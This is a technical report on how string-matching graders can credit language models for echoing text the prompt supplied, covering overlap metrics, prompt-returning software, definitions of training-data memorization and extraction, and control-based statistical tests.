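# Automated graders that credit models for repeating what the prompt already contained

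## How matching graders work and how a prompt can supply the match

A matching grader is a program that scores a language model's output by comparing it with a reference text, such as the correct answer to a question or a passage from a book. The model produces that output by continuing a text it is given, called the prompt. Researchers use matching graders to measure factual knowledge, programming skill, leaks of confidential text and how much training data a model can recite. The measurement fails when the prompt already contains some of the reference, because the model can copy it and get credit for knowledge or skill it did not show. This report uses "prompt echo" to mean output that matches the reference because the prompt supplied the matching text, whether the model copied all or part of it.

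### Why evaluators match strings

Evaluators can grade by code, by hand or with another language model as judge. In its advice to developers, Anthropic ranks code first as the fastest and most reliable option and says to avoid human grading if possible. It gives two one-line examples of grading by code. One tests whether the output equals the right answer, and the other tests whether the output contains a key phrase. Low cost is a large part of code grading's appeal, because an evaluator writes the questions once but pays for grading on every run, as Anthropic points out in a separate guide to building evaluations.

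The scale of current work strengthens the case for string matching. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) used a string-matching program to label 98,791 model answers right or wrong, far more than two people could mark by hand. Such a program also returns the same mark every time and needs no judge model, whose biases would affect the grades. Anthropic concedes that code lacks nuance. In particular, a string comparison can't show where the matching words came from, so it can't detect prompt echo.

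### The matching rules

Exact match gives credit only if the output and the reference are the same string. Evaluators often normalize both first to remove differences that do not matter. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit lowercases the text, strips white space and punctuation, and collapses articles, so " Paris. " counts as equal to "paris".

Substring match gives credit if the target appears anywhere in the output, so "The capital is Paris" passes for the target "Paris". *Standard Scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation framework Inspect, describes both rules, along with variants that require the target at the beginning or end of the output. In Inspect's source code, the substring scorer converts the model's completion and the target to lower case, then searches the completion for the target without using the prompt. Programs that make this kind of yes-or-no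 check are called string-match graders.

Overlap scores put a number on how much text two strings share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and one common version of n-gram overlap is a simple fraction:

n-gram overlap = (reference n-grams that occur in the output) / (all n-grams in the reference)

With n = 2, the reference "the cat sat up" and the output "the cat sat down" share two of the reference's three word pairs, so the score is 0.67. The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that occurs in both texts. For "the red kite flew" and "a red kite fell", it is "red kite", which is two words long. Some programs measure the length in characters or in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that language models process.

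ROUGE-L, a measure that comes from research on automatic summaries, tolerates gaps. It uses the longest common *subsequence*, meaning the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words stand between them. Call the length of that list L, the length of the reference m and the length of the output n. Then:

recall R = L / m

precision P = L / n

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (m + n)

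Take the reference "snow fell on the hills" and the output "snow fell last night on hills". The common subsequence is "snow fell on hills", so L is 4 and ROUGE-L is 8/11, or 0.73. The longest common substring of the same two texts is just "snow fell". (Some versions of ROUGE-L weight recall more heavily than precision; the formula above weights them equally.)

### One output under five rules

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model has memorized an old harbour log. The reference is an invented entry, "The ferry left Oban at nine with forty sheep and one priest aboard." The prompt is "Continue this entry from the harbour log: The ferry left Oban at nine with". The model outputs "The ferry left Oban at nine with two lorries and a dog aboard."

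The model got the cargo entirely wrong. Its output still shares a good deal of text with the reference, because the prompt supplied seven of the reference's thirteen words. The cue overlap is the share of the reference's words that the prompt supplied, 54% here. The table gives the scores for the full output and for what remains after cutting the seven words from both output and reference. The last column is an echo baseline, the score for submitting only the seven words from the prompt.

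| Rule | Full output | Without the prompt's words | Prompt's seven words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substring match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-gram overlap | 0.45 (5 of 11) | 0 (0 of 4) | 0.45 (5 of 11) |
| Longest common substring | 7 words | 1 word | 7 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The prompt's seven words alone score a ROUGE-L of 0.70, slightly more than the model's 0.69, which could be mistaken for a fairly good recollection of the log. The model scored lower because its wrong guesses about the cargo only reduced its precision. The 0.33 that remains after the cut comes from "and" and "aboard", which could appear in almost any sentence about a ferry's cargo, so a score above zero after the cut is still no evidence of memorization. The score also depends on how the evaluator makes the cut. If the seven words are removed from the output but not from the reference,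 ROUGE-L falls to 0.21.

Exact match and substring match grade this output correctly only because the target is a full sentence and the prompt stops halfway through it. If the evaluator had chosen the key phrase "left Oban at nine" as the target, the output would have received full marks.

### Routes from the prompt to the match

The simplest case is verbatim copying, where the prompt contains the reference, perhaps inside a document or a code file, and the model reproduces part of it. Sometimes the prompt asks the model to copy the text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of telling a chatbot to repeat the first sentence of a *Harry Potter* novel, which shows only that the chatbot follows instructions.

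A prompt can also produce a match by giving only part of the target as a cue. Suppose the target is the seven days of the week in order, and the prompt stops after Wednesday. The last four names are not in the prompt, but any competent model will add them, whether or not it has ever processed the document the evaluator has in mind. Deleting the prompt's words from the output would still leave those four names as apparent evidence that the model had processed it.

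Reassembly is harder to detect, because the prompt supplies the words separately and the model puts them in the right order. Cooper illustrates this with an invented piece of *Lord of the Rings* fan fiction. The prompt is a plot summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and a companion called Sam decide to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the invented text. Most of those words were in the summary, but the longest run the summary and the phrase share is four words, "down to the marsh". Trimming removes the parts of a match that also occur in the prompt, but it would leave this phrase untouched if it only removed runs of five words or more. Cooper's complaint is that a count of matching runs gives the same result for rearranged words and remembered ones, not that models only ever rearrange their prompts.

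### Software that returns the prompt with the completion

In the remaining route, the model doesn't have to copy anything. Many language models extend a single sequence of tokens, and the software around them often returns the whole sequence, including the prompt. If the grader receives that text as the model's output, it can match any word in the prompt.

One of the most widely used tools for running open models returns the prompt along with the generated text by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a text-generation option named `return_full_text`, which is true unless the developer changes it. Setting it to false returns only the generated text. The option was added to the library later, in a code change titled *Adding a new `return_full_text` parameter to TextGenerationPipeline*. The developers explained that callers otherwise needed an extra step to remove their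 own input, and they made the parameter optional for backward compatibility. Chat output can also include the prompt. In Hugging Face's example of a question about the capital of France, the software returns a list containing both the user's question and the answer, so a grader that searches the whole list also searches the question.

Two outputs in a tutorial in the same *Transformers documentation* show the difference between a returned prompt and copying by the model. The prompt is "I am a cat." When the model always picks the most likely next token, the returned text contains that sentence four times, once from the prompt and three times from the model. With random sampling, the returned text opens with the prompt and goes on to describe an indoor-only cat. A substring grader searching for "I am a cat" would pass both texts. If it first removed the prompt from the start of each, the repetitive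 text would still pass because the model itself copied the sentence, but the sampled text would fail.

garak, a program that scans language models for security weaknesses, performs this kind of removal through an option named `deprefix`, which is on by default. The stated reason is that "some models return the prompt as part of their output". The scanner's connector for Hugging Face's online service has a similar setting, `deprefix_prompt`, and garak turns that on by default too. Both address text at the start of the output. A sentence that the model copies into the middle of its answer stays where it is.

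Models differ in whether their output includes the prompt. Alexszen, a user on Hugging Face's forum, found in *Generate() returns full prompt plus answer* that Mistral models and Phi-2 returned the prompt with the answer, while Flan-T5 returned only the answer. This is because Flan-T5 reads its input with one component and writes a separate output sequence with another, whereas Mistral models and Phi-2 continue the input itself. A comparison that graded the raw text from all of them would favour the models that return their prompts. The reply on the forum suggested counting the tokens in the prompt and dropping that many from the start of the result before converting the rest into text. That is safer than comparing strings, since the conversion can change a space or drop a special symbol, so that the returned prompt no longer matches the original.

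Hugging Face also offers a `return_full_text` switch for models it serves online. According to its *Text Generation* page, the switch controls "whether to prepend the prompt to the generated text". In *API parameter `"return_full_text": false` doesn't work*, a user named maxikq reported setting it to false and still getting the input back. One undiagnosed complaint is weak evidence about the service, but it is a good reason to read a few raw outputs before trusting a setting.

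### When echo counts as an error

However the prompt supplies the match, the evaluator has to determine whether the output would have matched even if the model had lacked the knowledge or skill under test.

For some tests, anyone can work out in advance what a model would score by picking answers from the prompt at random. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Alves and Vermeersch put the answer options into the prompt, so the model could copy a correct answer without knowing anything. Each question has 7.0 options on average, of which 3.1 are correct, and a model that picked at random would score about 0.45. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very little evidence that the model knew the answers, even though every matching answer is true.

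Other tasks call for copying. SQuAD, a reading test, pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer, and the model must pick out the right words. To keep models from skipping that choice, Alves and Vermeersch limit the answer's length. Their grader gives full marks to an answer that contains the reference and stays within the limit, which is five times the reference's length or fifteen tokens more than that length, whichever is greater. For a three-token reference, the limit is eighteen tokens. A model that returns the whole passage exceeds the limit and is scored on word overlap instead, using the same 2PR / (P + R) formula as ROUGE-L but ignoring word order. A 120-token passage that contains the three reference tokens once would score about 0.05, and the grader requires 0.8.

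The same passage, question and output would not be evidence that the model remembered the article from its training. Whether echo is an error depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. Asking a model to quote a clause from a contract in the prompt is a fair test of whether it can quote, but not of whether the contract was in its training data.

### Memorization, extraction and false positives

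Claims about training data need to distinguish memorization from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorization is the storage of a piece of training text in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction means getting the model to output text that it has memorized. Cooper describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can memorize text that no known prompt makes it output, so a failed extraction does not rule out memorization. Extraction does require memorization, so when researchers find training text in an output, they usually conclude that the weights contained it. Prompt echo breaks this inference, because the model could have copied the text from the prompt.

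The false-positive rate measures how often a grader makes this kind of mistake. It is the share of cases *without* the property in question that the grader nevertheless marks as having it:

false-positive rate = (cases without the property that the grader marks as having it) / (all cases without the property)

To estimate how often a grader wrongly reports memorization, researchers can run a matched control, which applies the same prompts and scoring to comparable text that could not have been in the model's training data. Cooper suggests using books published after training ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader flags 12 of 200 such passages as memorized, a rate of 6%. It then flags 80 of 1,000 passages that were in the training data. If the model had memorized none of them, the grader would still have flagged about 60. Assuming the grader catches every memorized passage, the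 best estimate is that the model memorized about 21 of the 1,000, roughly a quarter of the raw count.

Researchers keep this rate low mainly by requiring long matches. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper, who adds that researchers in the field consider a false claim of memorization much worse than a missed one. Long matches help because each additional word makes a coincidence less likely. As a crude illustration, a model with a one-in-three chance of matching each next word through general fluency alone would match five words in a row about once in 243 attempts, and 37 words less than once in 10^17.

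That arithmetic assumes the prompt reveals nothing about the passage. A detailed cue might raise the chance per word to 90%, and the model would then match five words in 59% of attempts and 37 words in about 2%. Requiring a long match still protects well against reassembly, and Cooper considers it effectively impossible for a 200-word verbatim span to arise that way. But it doesn't protect against copying, because a capable model can reproduce 200 words as easily as five if the prompt contains the whole passage.

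## Asking a model to repeat a text

The simplest way to put a whole passage into a prompt is to ask the model to repeat it. Researchers had to deal with such requests as soon as they tried to define extraction for large language models. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string s of length N extractable if there is some prefix c for which

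s = the string s′ of length N with the highest f(s′ | c)

Here f(s′ | c) is the probability the model gives to s′ following the text c. Informally, a string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. Nobody can check every string of length N, so in practice whatever the model writes under an ordinary generation method is used instead. One such method is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

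### Definitions that allow copying

The definition puts no limit on c. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that many models will correctly follow the instruction "Repeat the following sentence", which makes any string count as known to the model. Even a newly invented sentence would qualify, because the definition doesn't mention training data. They also define a stronger kind of memorization, for strings that occur in only a few training documents, but a sentence from one of those documents still meets that definition if the model repeats it on request.

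A rule against outputs that copy the prompt exactly would not solve the problem. The footnote gives the example of asking a model to put a sentence into lower case. The output then differs from the prompt, although the prompt supplied every word. Carlini and colleagues knew of no simple refinement that would exclude all such requests, so they left the definition unchanged and used only short prefixes in their experiments.

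Those experiments used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some prompts were only the marker that starts a document, and the others added 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web. The model then wrote 256 tokens. A ten-token prompt can't contain a long passage, so a long match between the output and the training data can't have been copied from the prompt. The team picked out 1,800 outputs as likely cases of memorization and confirmed with GPT-2's developers that 604 of them contained training text.

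Short prompts did not prevent every kind of false positive. The team first ranked outputs by the probability the model assigned them, and many of the top-ranked outputs were not memorized. Most of these repeated one phrase, such as "I love you", many times. The model also often counted from 1 to 100, a sequence it had presumably seen many times, but this is little evidence that it memorized any particular document. To filter out such outputs, the team compared the model's probability with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it.

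Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader definition in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. A training example x is "extractably memorized" if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce x. Invented sentences no longer qualify, because x must come from the training set, but text repeated from the prompt still can. The adversary can paste a paragraph of Wikipedia into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and if that paragraph was in the training data, it counts as extractably memorized.

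This is unlikely to have happened in the same paper's experiments. Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and counted an output only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. They chose 50 by comparing news articles written after the training data had been collected. Apart from direct quotations, no two articles shared a run of more than 25 tokens, and the team doubled that figure to be safe. The check is good evidence that two writers rarely produce the same 50 tokens by coincidence, but it doesn't cover copied text, because the team deliberately excluded quotations.

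They also define *discoverable* memorization, now a standard test. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the ending. Given about 50 tokens of context, many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data. This is a much better test than asking for repetition because the prompt contains the text before the target rather than the target itself, though that text can still serve as a cue.

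### The same request for older and newer passages

Researchers can run a matched control instead of restricting the prompts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with the request to repeat in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public. They took the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries in the training data and 3,000 entries from after the data was collected. Each prompt told the model to repeat the text "exactly, word for word" and add nothing. An output passed only if it matched the passage character for character.

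The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages (95% confidence interval 68.4% to 71.7%) and 70.6% of the later ones (69.0% to 72.3%). The intervals mostly overlap. If the team had tested only the training passages, the grader would have scored the model as reproducing 70% of them verbatim, which looks like an alarming amount of memorization.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a passage was in the training data, and then sees the model repeat it. The model repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of later ones, so the updated chance is 0.701 / (0.701 + 0.706), or 49.8%, and the success is no evidence that the passage was in the training data. If the model had repeated only 7% of the later passages, the same success would have raised the chance to 91%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the model repeats training passages than later ones, which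 a high success rate alone doesn't show.

The model may still have memorized some of the 3,000 training passages, but this prompt can't reveal which ones.

### Turning controls into a threshold

Results this lopsided are clear without a statistical test. Most cases are less clear, so researchers need a rule for how far a passage must stand out from the controls. Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a general statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones. It works with any score that rises when the model produces the passage more easily.

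They mostly use the probability that the model generates the passage word for word. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Before looking at any scores, the researcher fixes the model, the way it generates text, the rule for writing prompts, the score and the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α. The next step is to collect N matched controls, which should resemble the passages under test in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score. The researcher runs exactly the same procedure on the controls and on the passage under test, called the candidate, and then computes a p-value:

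p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. The p-value is therefore the share of all N + 1 passages that score at least as high as the candidate, and a small value means hardly any controls score that high. The researcher claims memorization if p is at most α.

The same rule can be written as a threshold. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score, and a candidate must score strictly above it to pass. If K is 0, there are too few controls for the chosen α, and no candidate can pass.

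A candidate from outside the training data passes with a probability of at most K/(N + 1), which is never more than α. The proof relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that if the candidate was not in the training data, its score and the control scores are equally likely to occur in any order. In other words, nothing about how the researcher chose or tested the candidate would make it tend to score higher or lower than a control. Its rank is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to N + 1, so the chance that it ranks in the top K, as it must to pass, is K/(N + 1). Ties can only lower this chance, because the rule counts them against the candidate.

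The test also relies on exchangeability to guard against prompt echo. If the prompts supply the target for both candidates and controls, all the scores rise, and so does the threshold. But if the prompts reveal more about the candidates than about the controls, the candidates will score higher even if the model has memorized nothing. For example, asking the model to repeat training passages but continue control passages would produce a huge difference in scores that wouldn't be evidence of memorization.

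### An example with 99 controls

Suppose a researcher has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. N + 1 is 100, so K is 5. The five highest control scores, invented for this example, are 0.62, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, 0.18. At a rate of 1%, K is 1, so a candidate has to score above the highest control, 0.62.

| Candidate's score | Controls at or above it | p-value | Memorization claim at 5% | Memorization claim at 1% |
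|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.18 | 5 | 0.06 | No | No |

Testing at 0.5% would require more controls. With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so even a candidate with a score of 1 would fail.

If the prompts had contained the whole target, the fifth-highest control might have scored 0.998, and a candidate that scored 0.97 would have failed, although it passed easily before. In the repetition experiment, where each output either passed or failed, about 2,118 of the 3,000 controls passed. Any training passage that the model repeated therefore has a p-value of about 2,119/3,001, or 0.71. That result doesn't support a claim of memorization, and we can conclude this without banning the prompt.

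The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 controls that the researcher might have drawn. One set may contain unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too lenient. If no scores are tied, the true false-positive rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would lie between 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of sets.

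### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues then applied the test to a more realistic task, completing a passage. They used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which was not trained to follow instructions. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly, using greedy decoding.

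| Length of ending | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from controls | False-positive rate as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The false-positive rates come from the p-value formula, so they are slightly higher than the raw rates for the controls. The model completed 91 of the 5,000 controls with 10-token endings, which gives (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84%. With 50-token endings it completed one, which gives 2/5,001, or 0.04%. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so 0.04% is probably too high.

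About a quarter of the apparent extraction with 10-token endings therefore matches what the model achieves on text it has never seen. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all 377 completed passages as memorized, though this comparison doesn't identify which ones were.

These false positives occur because the endings are predictable, whereas in the repetition experiment the prompts contained the endings. If an entry begins by naming a young French footballer and the club he joined last summer, a fluent model can easily guess that the next words are "as a midfielder" or something equally routine. With 5,000 attempts, some guesses will be right for ten tokens in a row. Echo can also contribute, for example when the ending repeats the club's name. The controls account for both effects, since newer entries contain the same stock phrases and repeat names just as often.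 They don't show how much each effect contributes, but a researcher measuring only memorization doesn't need to know.

Very short endings are almost useless as evidence. When the ending was a single token, the model got it right for 65% of training passages and 58% of control passages. The gap was widest, at 10 percentage points, when the ending was about three tokens long, but the false-positive rate at that length was still about 22%.

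When the two tests have about the same false-positive rate, the 50-token test finds more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token test. The 10-token test appeared to find more under pass-or-fail scoring (7.54% minus 1.84%, against 0.74% minus 0.04%), but its false-positive rate was much higher. To compare the tests fairly, Cooper and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with the probability of each ending and set both false-positive rates to about 0.1%. The threshold for 10-token endings was then 0.95, so the model had to be nearly certain of the ending. For 50-token endings it was 0.0000089, because the model gave almost every unseen ending a far smaller probability than that. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the 50-token test found memorization in 2.64% of the training passages and the 10-token test in 1.06%.

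The same controls deal with the false positives in the GPT-2 study. Cooper and colleagues informally tried repetitive prompts on Llama 3.1 70B, including the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" written out several times. The model continued the nonsense as readily as "I love you". A control made of repeated nonsense would therefore score as high as the familiar phrase, so no special filter would be needed. They did not test this at scale.

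### What can go wrong with the controls

A newer document can contain old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, and ten of them were among the highest-scoring controls. This contamination raises the threshold, so the test underestimates memorization. At the strictest setting, where a candidate has to beat the best control, removing the 12 passages raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06%.

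Poor matching is more dangerous because it can produce false claims. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, perhaps because their writing is less formulaic, the threshold will be too low and the real false-positive rate will exceed the stated one. Sometimes no good match exists. For example, the Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of most models, and there are no new Arthur Conan Doyle stories to use as controls. Researchers can use recent mysteries by other authors, but they have to disclose this, and it weakens their claim.

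The test can also miss memorization, so a low rate of detected memorization can simply mean that the prompts were poor. This matters when a developer wants to show that a model is safe to release.

Another limit is that the guarantee covers each candidate separately. If a researcher tested 5,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 1% and none of them had been in the training data, about 50 would pass. A researcher who wants at most a 5% chance of even one false claim can apply the standard correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 5,000 controls, that allows at most 250 candidates.

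The guarantee doesn't apply to a single book, because there is no population to sample from. Cooper and colleagues take a newer book by the same author, remove its quotations from older works, and use its highest-scoring passage as the threshold for the older book. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, the newer book was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. The threshold was 10^-21, and passages above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

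A probability of 10^-21 is far above what the model assigns to most unseen prose of that length, but extracting the passage by sampling is impossible in practice, because a 95% chance of success would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose a definition of extractable memorization with two conditions. The passage's probability must exceed a threshold set by matched controls, and the model must be nearly certain to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. The first condition also closes the gap in the 2020 and 2023 definitions, since a request for repetition works equally well on the controls. It also covers less obvious leaks, such as computer-optimized prompts that include words from the target.

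### Giving the model less of the source

Another way to test how much a model's output depends on the prompt is to vary how much source text the prompt supplies. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did this with three models whose entire training data is public. They studied *propensity*, which is how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to make it do so, rather than its ability to do so under attack.

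They used five kinds of prompt. The first was only the marker that starts a document, and the second added one common word such as "The". The third was a single everyday sentence, and the fourth was a single sentence that resembled the training data in subject and style. The fifth, used for the attack, was the first 50 tokens of a real training document. To keep the single sentences from becoming attacks by accident, they searched the training data for each one and discarded any that occurred there. For the largest of the three datasets, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday sentences.

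For each kind of prompt, they collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the whole training dataset for matching text. They searched only for the continuation, so a prompt returned by the software could not count as a match. The table gives the share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the dataset, excluding runs that just repeat the same text. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text (Common Pile). DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text (Dynaword), and OLMo 3 32B is a larger model trained mostly on web pages (Dolma 3).

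| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

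Among the prompts that contain real sentences, the results are what one would expect. Everyday sentences rarely lead to long matches, sentences closer to the training data do so somewhat more often, and actual training text does so much more often. But in three of the four columns, the models reproduced the most training text when the prompt gave them nothing. (The exception, DFM Decoder on Common Pile, has a simple explanation: without a prompt the model mostly writes Danish, and Common Pile is in English.)

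An empty prompt contains nothing to copy, so the long matches in the top row can't have come from the prompt. Most of them are boilerplate. When Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of OLMo 3's matching outputs, 72 were code or coding exercises, while about half of Comma's were software licences and code. Such text often occurs many times in the training data, but duplication doesn't explain all the matches. If we count only runs whose first 50 tokens occur once in the dataset, Comma still produced long matches in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% under attack.

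To summarize such comparisons, they divide the rate without an attack by the sum of the rates with and without one:

propensity score = rate without attack / (rate without attack + rate under attack)

A score of 0.5 means that the model reproduces training text equally often in both cases. OLMo 3 scores 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, with an empty prompt and about 0.08 with everyday sentences, so the same model can look very prone or hardly prone to reproducing its training data, depending on the prompt. Barmina and colleagues also report the underlying rates, because two rates of 1% give the same score as two rates of 40%.

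The study had no matched controls, and its 50-token minimum comes from earlier research. As a rough check on coincidence, the team measured the longest part of each single-sentence prompt that appeared in the training data. These parts averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompts averaged just 11 to 15 tokens and few could have reached 50. All the models were base models, so the results may not hold for chatbots.

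The bottom row of the table could still include echo. A model that copied its 50-token prompt into the continuation could score a long match, because the prompt is training text. The filter for loops would not catch a single copy, since it removes only text that repeats at least three times. Under attack, the models gave the document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, far less often than they produced a long match. Barmina and colleagues conclude that most of the long matches came from other documents. Removing the prompt's own text from the matches would show whether some of them were copies of the prompt.

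## Optimized prompts that contain part of the target

A prompt that asks a model to repeat a passage has to contain the whole passage plus the request, so it is always longer than the passage. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) bases a memorization test on this fact. A researcher may use any prompt that makes the model output the target, even gibberish, but the target counts as memorized only if the prompt is shorter than the target.

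### The adversarial compression ratio

For a given model and target text, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR = (tokens in the target) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces the target)

The model must produce the target exactly under greedy decoding. A ratio above 1 counts as memorization. The reasoning is that if ten tokens are enough to get a thirty-token sentence, the rest of the sentence must have come from the model's weights.

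Nobody can try every prompt, so a program searches for a short one. It starts from random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target more probable, trying shorter prompts after a success and longer ones after a failure. A better search might find a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low.

The length limit rules out plain repetition. If the target has 23 tokens and the request to repeat it adds five, the ratio is 23/28, or 0.82. But the limit applies only to the number of tokens in the prompt, so a 22-token prompt could contain 22 of the target's 23 tokens and still pass if the model added the last one.

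Schwarzschild and colleagues' opening example has some overlap. The target, "To be or not to be, that is the question", is 12 tokens long with its full stop, and the search found the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!", so the ratio of target length to prompt length is 3. The prompt contains the first two words of the target, but this matters little here because it doesn't supply the rest. Partial copying is a bigger problem when the ratio is close to 1.

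Predictable text can also pass. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which gets a very high ratio from a chat model. They set such cases aside as a grey area because they are mainly interested in creative works.

### Random strings and news sentences

To check for false positives, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the search on text from outside the training data. They used 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens, and sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. The search never found a prompt shorter than its target, so they concluded that the method seems "robust against false positives".

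The result for the random strings was almost guaranteed. With greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one output. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as prompts of nine tokens or fewer. So at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the model has memorized.

The news sentences are a much better control, because ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens and a short prompt might be enough to produce it. However, Cooper and colleagues object that both controls used only Pythia, a family of open models, while some of the main results are for Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5. They also point out that neither control resembles the famous quotations that many of the claims are based on. A short, neatly phrased saying may be easier to elicit than a sentence from a news report, even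 if the model has never processed either.

Another experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues comes closer. On Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1. After ChatGPT paraphrased them, 11% still did, and the average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the ratio measures memory for exact wording. That seems right, but if the paraphrases were all new text, the false-positive rate would be 11%, almost a quarter of the 47% for the originals. The true rate may be lower, since a paraphrase can leave half of a quotation intact.

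*Obliviate* (2025), which presents a method for stopping a model from reproducing chosen texts verbatim, includes a similar control on a Llama model. The targets were the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*, and the controls were rephrased versions that were not in the model's training data. After the treatment, the original sentences had ratios below 1, and the rephrased ones had similar ratios. The rephrased sentences are closer to the targets in style and content than news reports are, but five sentences are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

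### A quotation from after the training cutoff

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on two sports quotations. The first is the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which is common on the web. The second is a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ends. Brunson said that "you're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario" but must then "go do something about it".

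| Quotation | Target tokens | Prompt tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both ratios are above 1, so the test would classify the sentence as memorized, even though it was first spoken after the model was trained.

The Gretzky prompt is a jumble of names and fragments in several languages, with no words from the quotation. The Brunson prompt contains "allowed", "worst", "think", "go", "do", "about", "possible" and "scenario", mixed with nonsense and partly out of order. The model had to reassemble these words and add mostly small ones such as "to" and "the". The longest run of words that the prompt shares with the quotation is two, so trimming runs of five words or more would remove nothing. But a single case can't establish that the reused words were necessary, since a search that avoided them might also have succeeded.

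Cooper and colleagues had to relax the test's success condition to get these results. The released code feeds the model the correct target and checks whether the model's top choice at every position is the right next token, rather than comparing the text the model writes with the target. In theory this check is equivalent to greedy decoding. But the search stops at the first prompt that passes, when the right token is often only barely ahead. Tiny numerical differences between the two computations can then put another token first, and the model departs from the target. In 11 of 16 runs, the code reported success for a prompt that did not produce the target.

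They therefore counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 0.9. For a 23-token target, sampling from the model would then produce the whole sentence in at least about 9% of attempts (0.9^23). This threshold doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding would produce the sentence. The Brunson result is therefore a false positive for a close variant of the published test. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the code problem affected the published ratios.

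The results also don't show that the model failed to memorize Gretzky's line. Its ratio is higher than Brunson's, but with only one matched control, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

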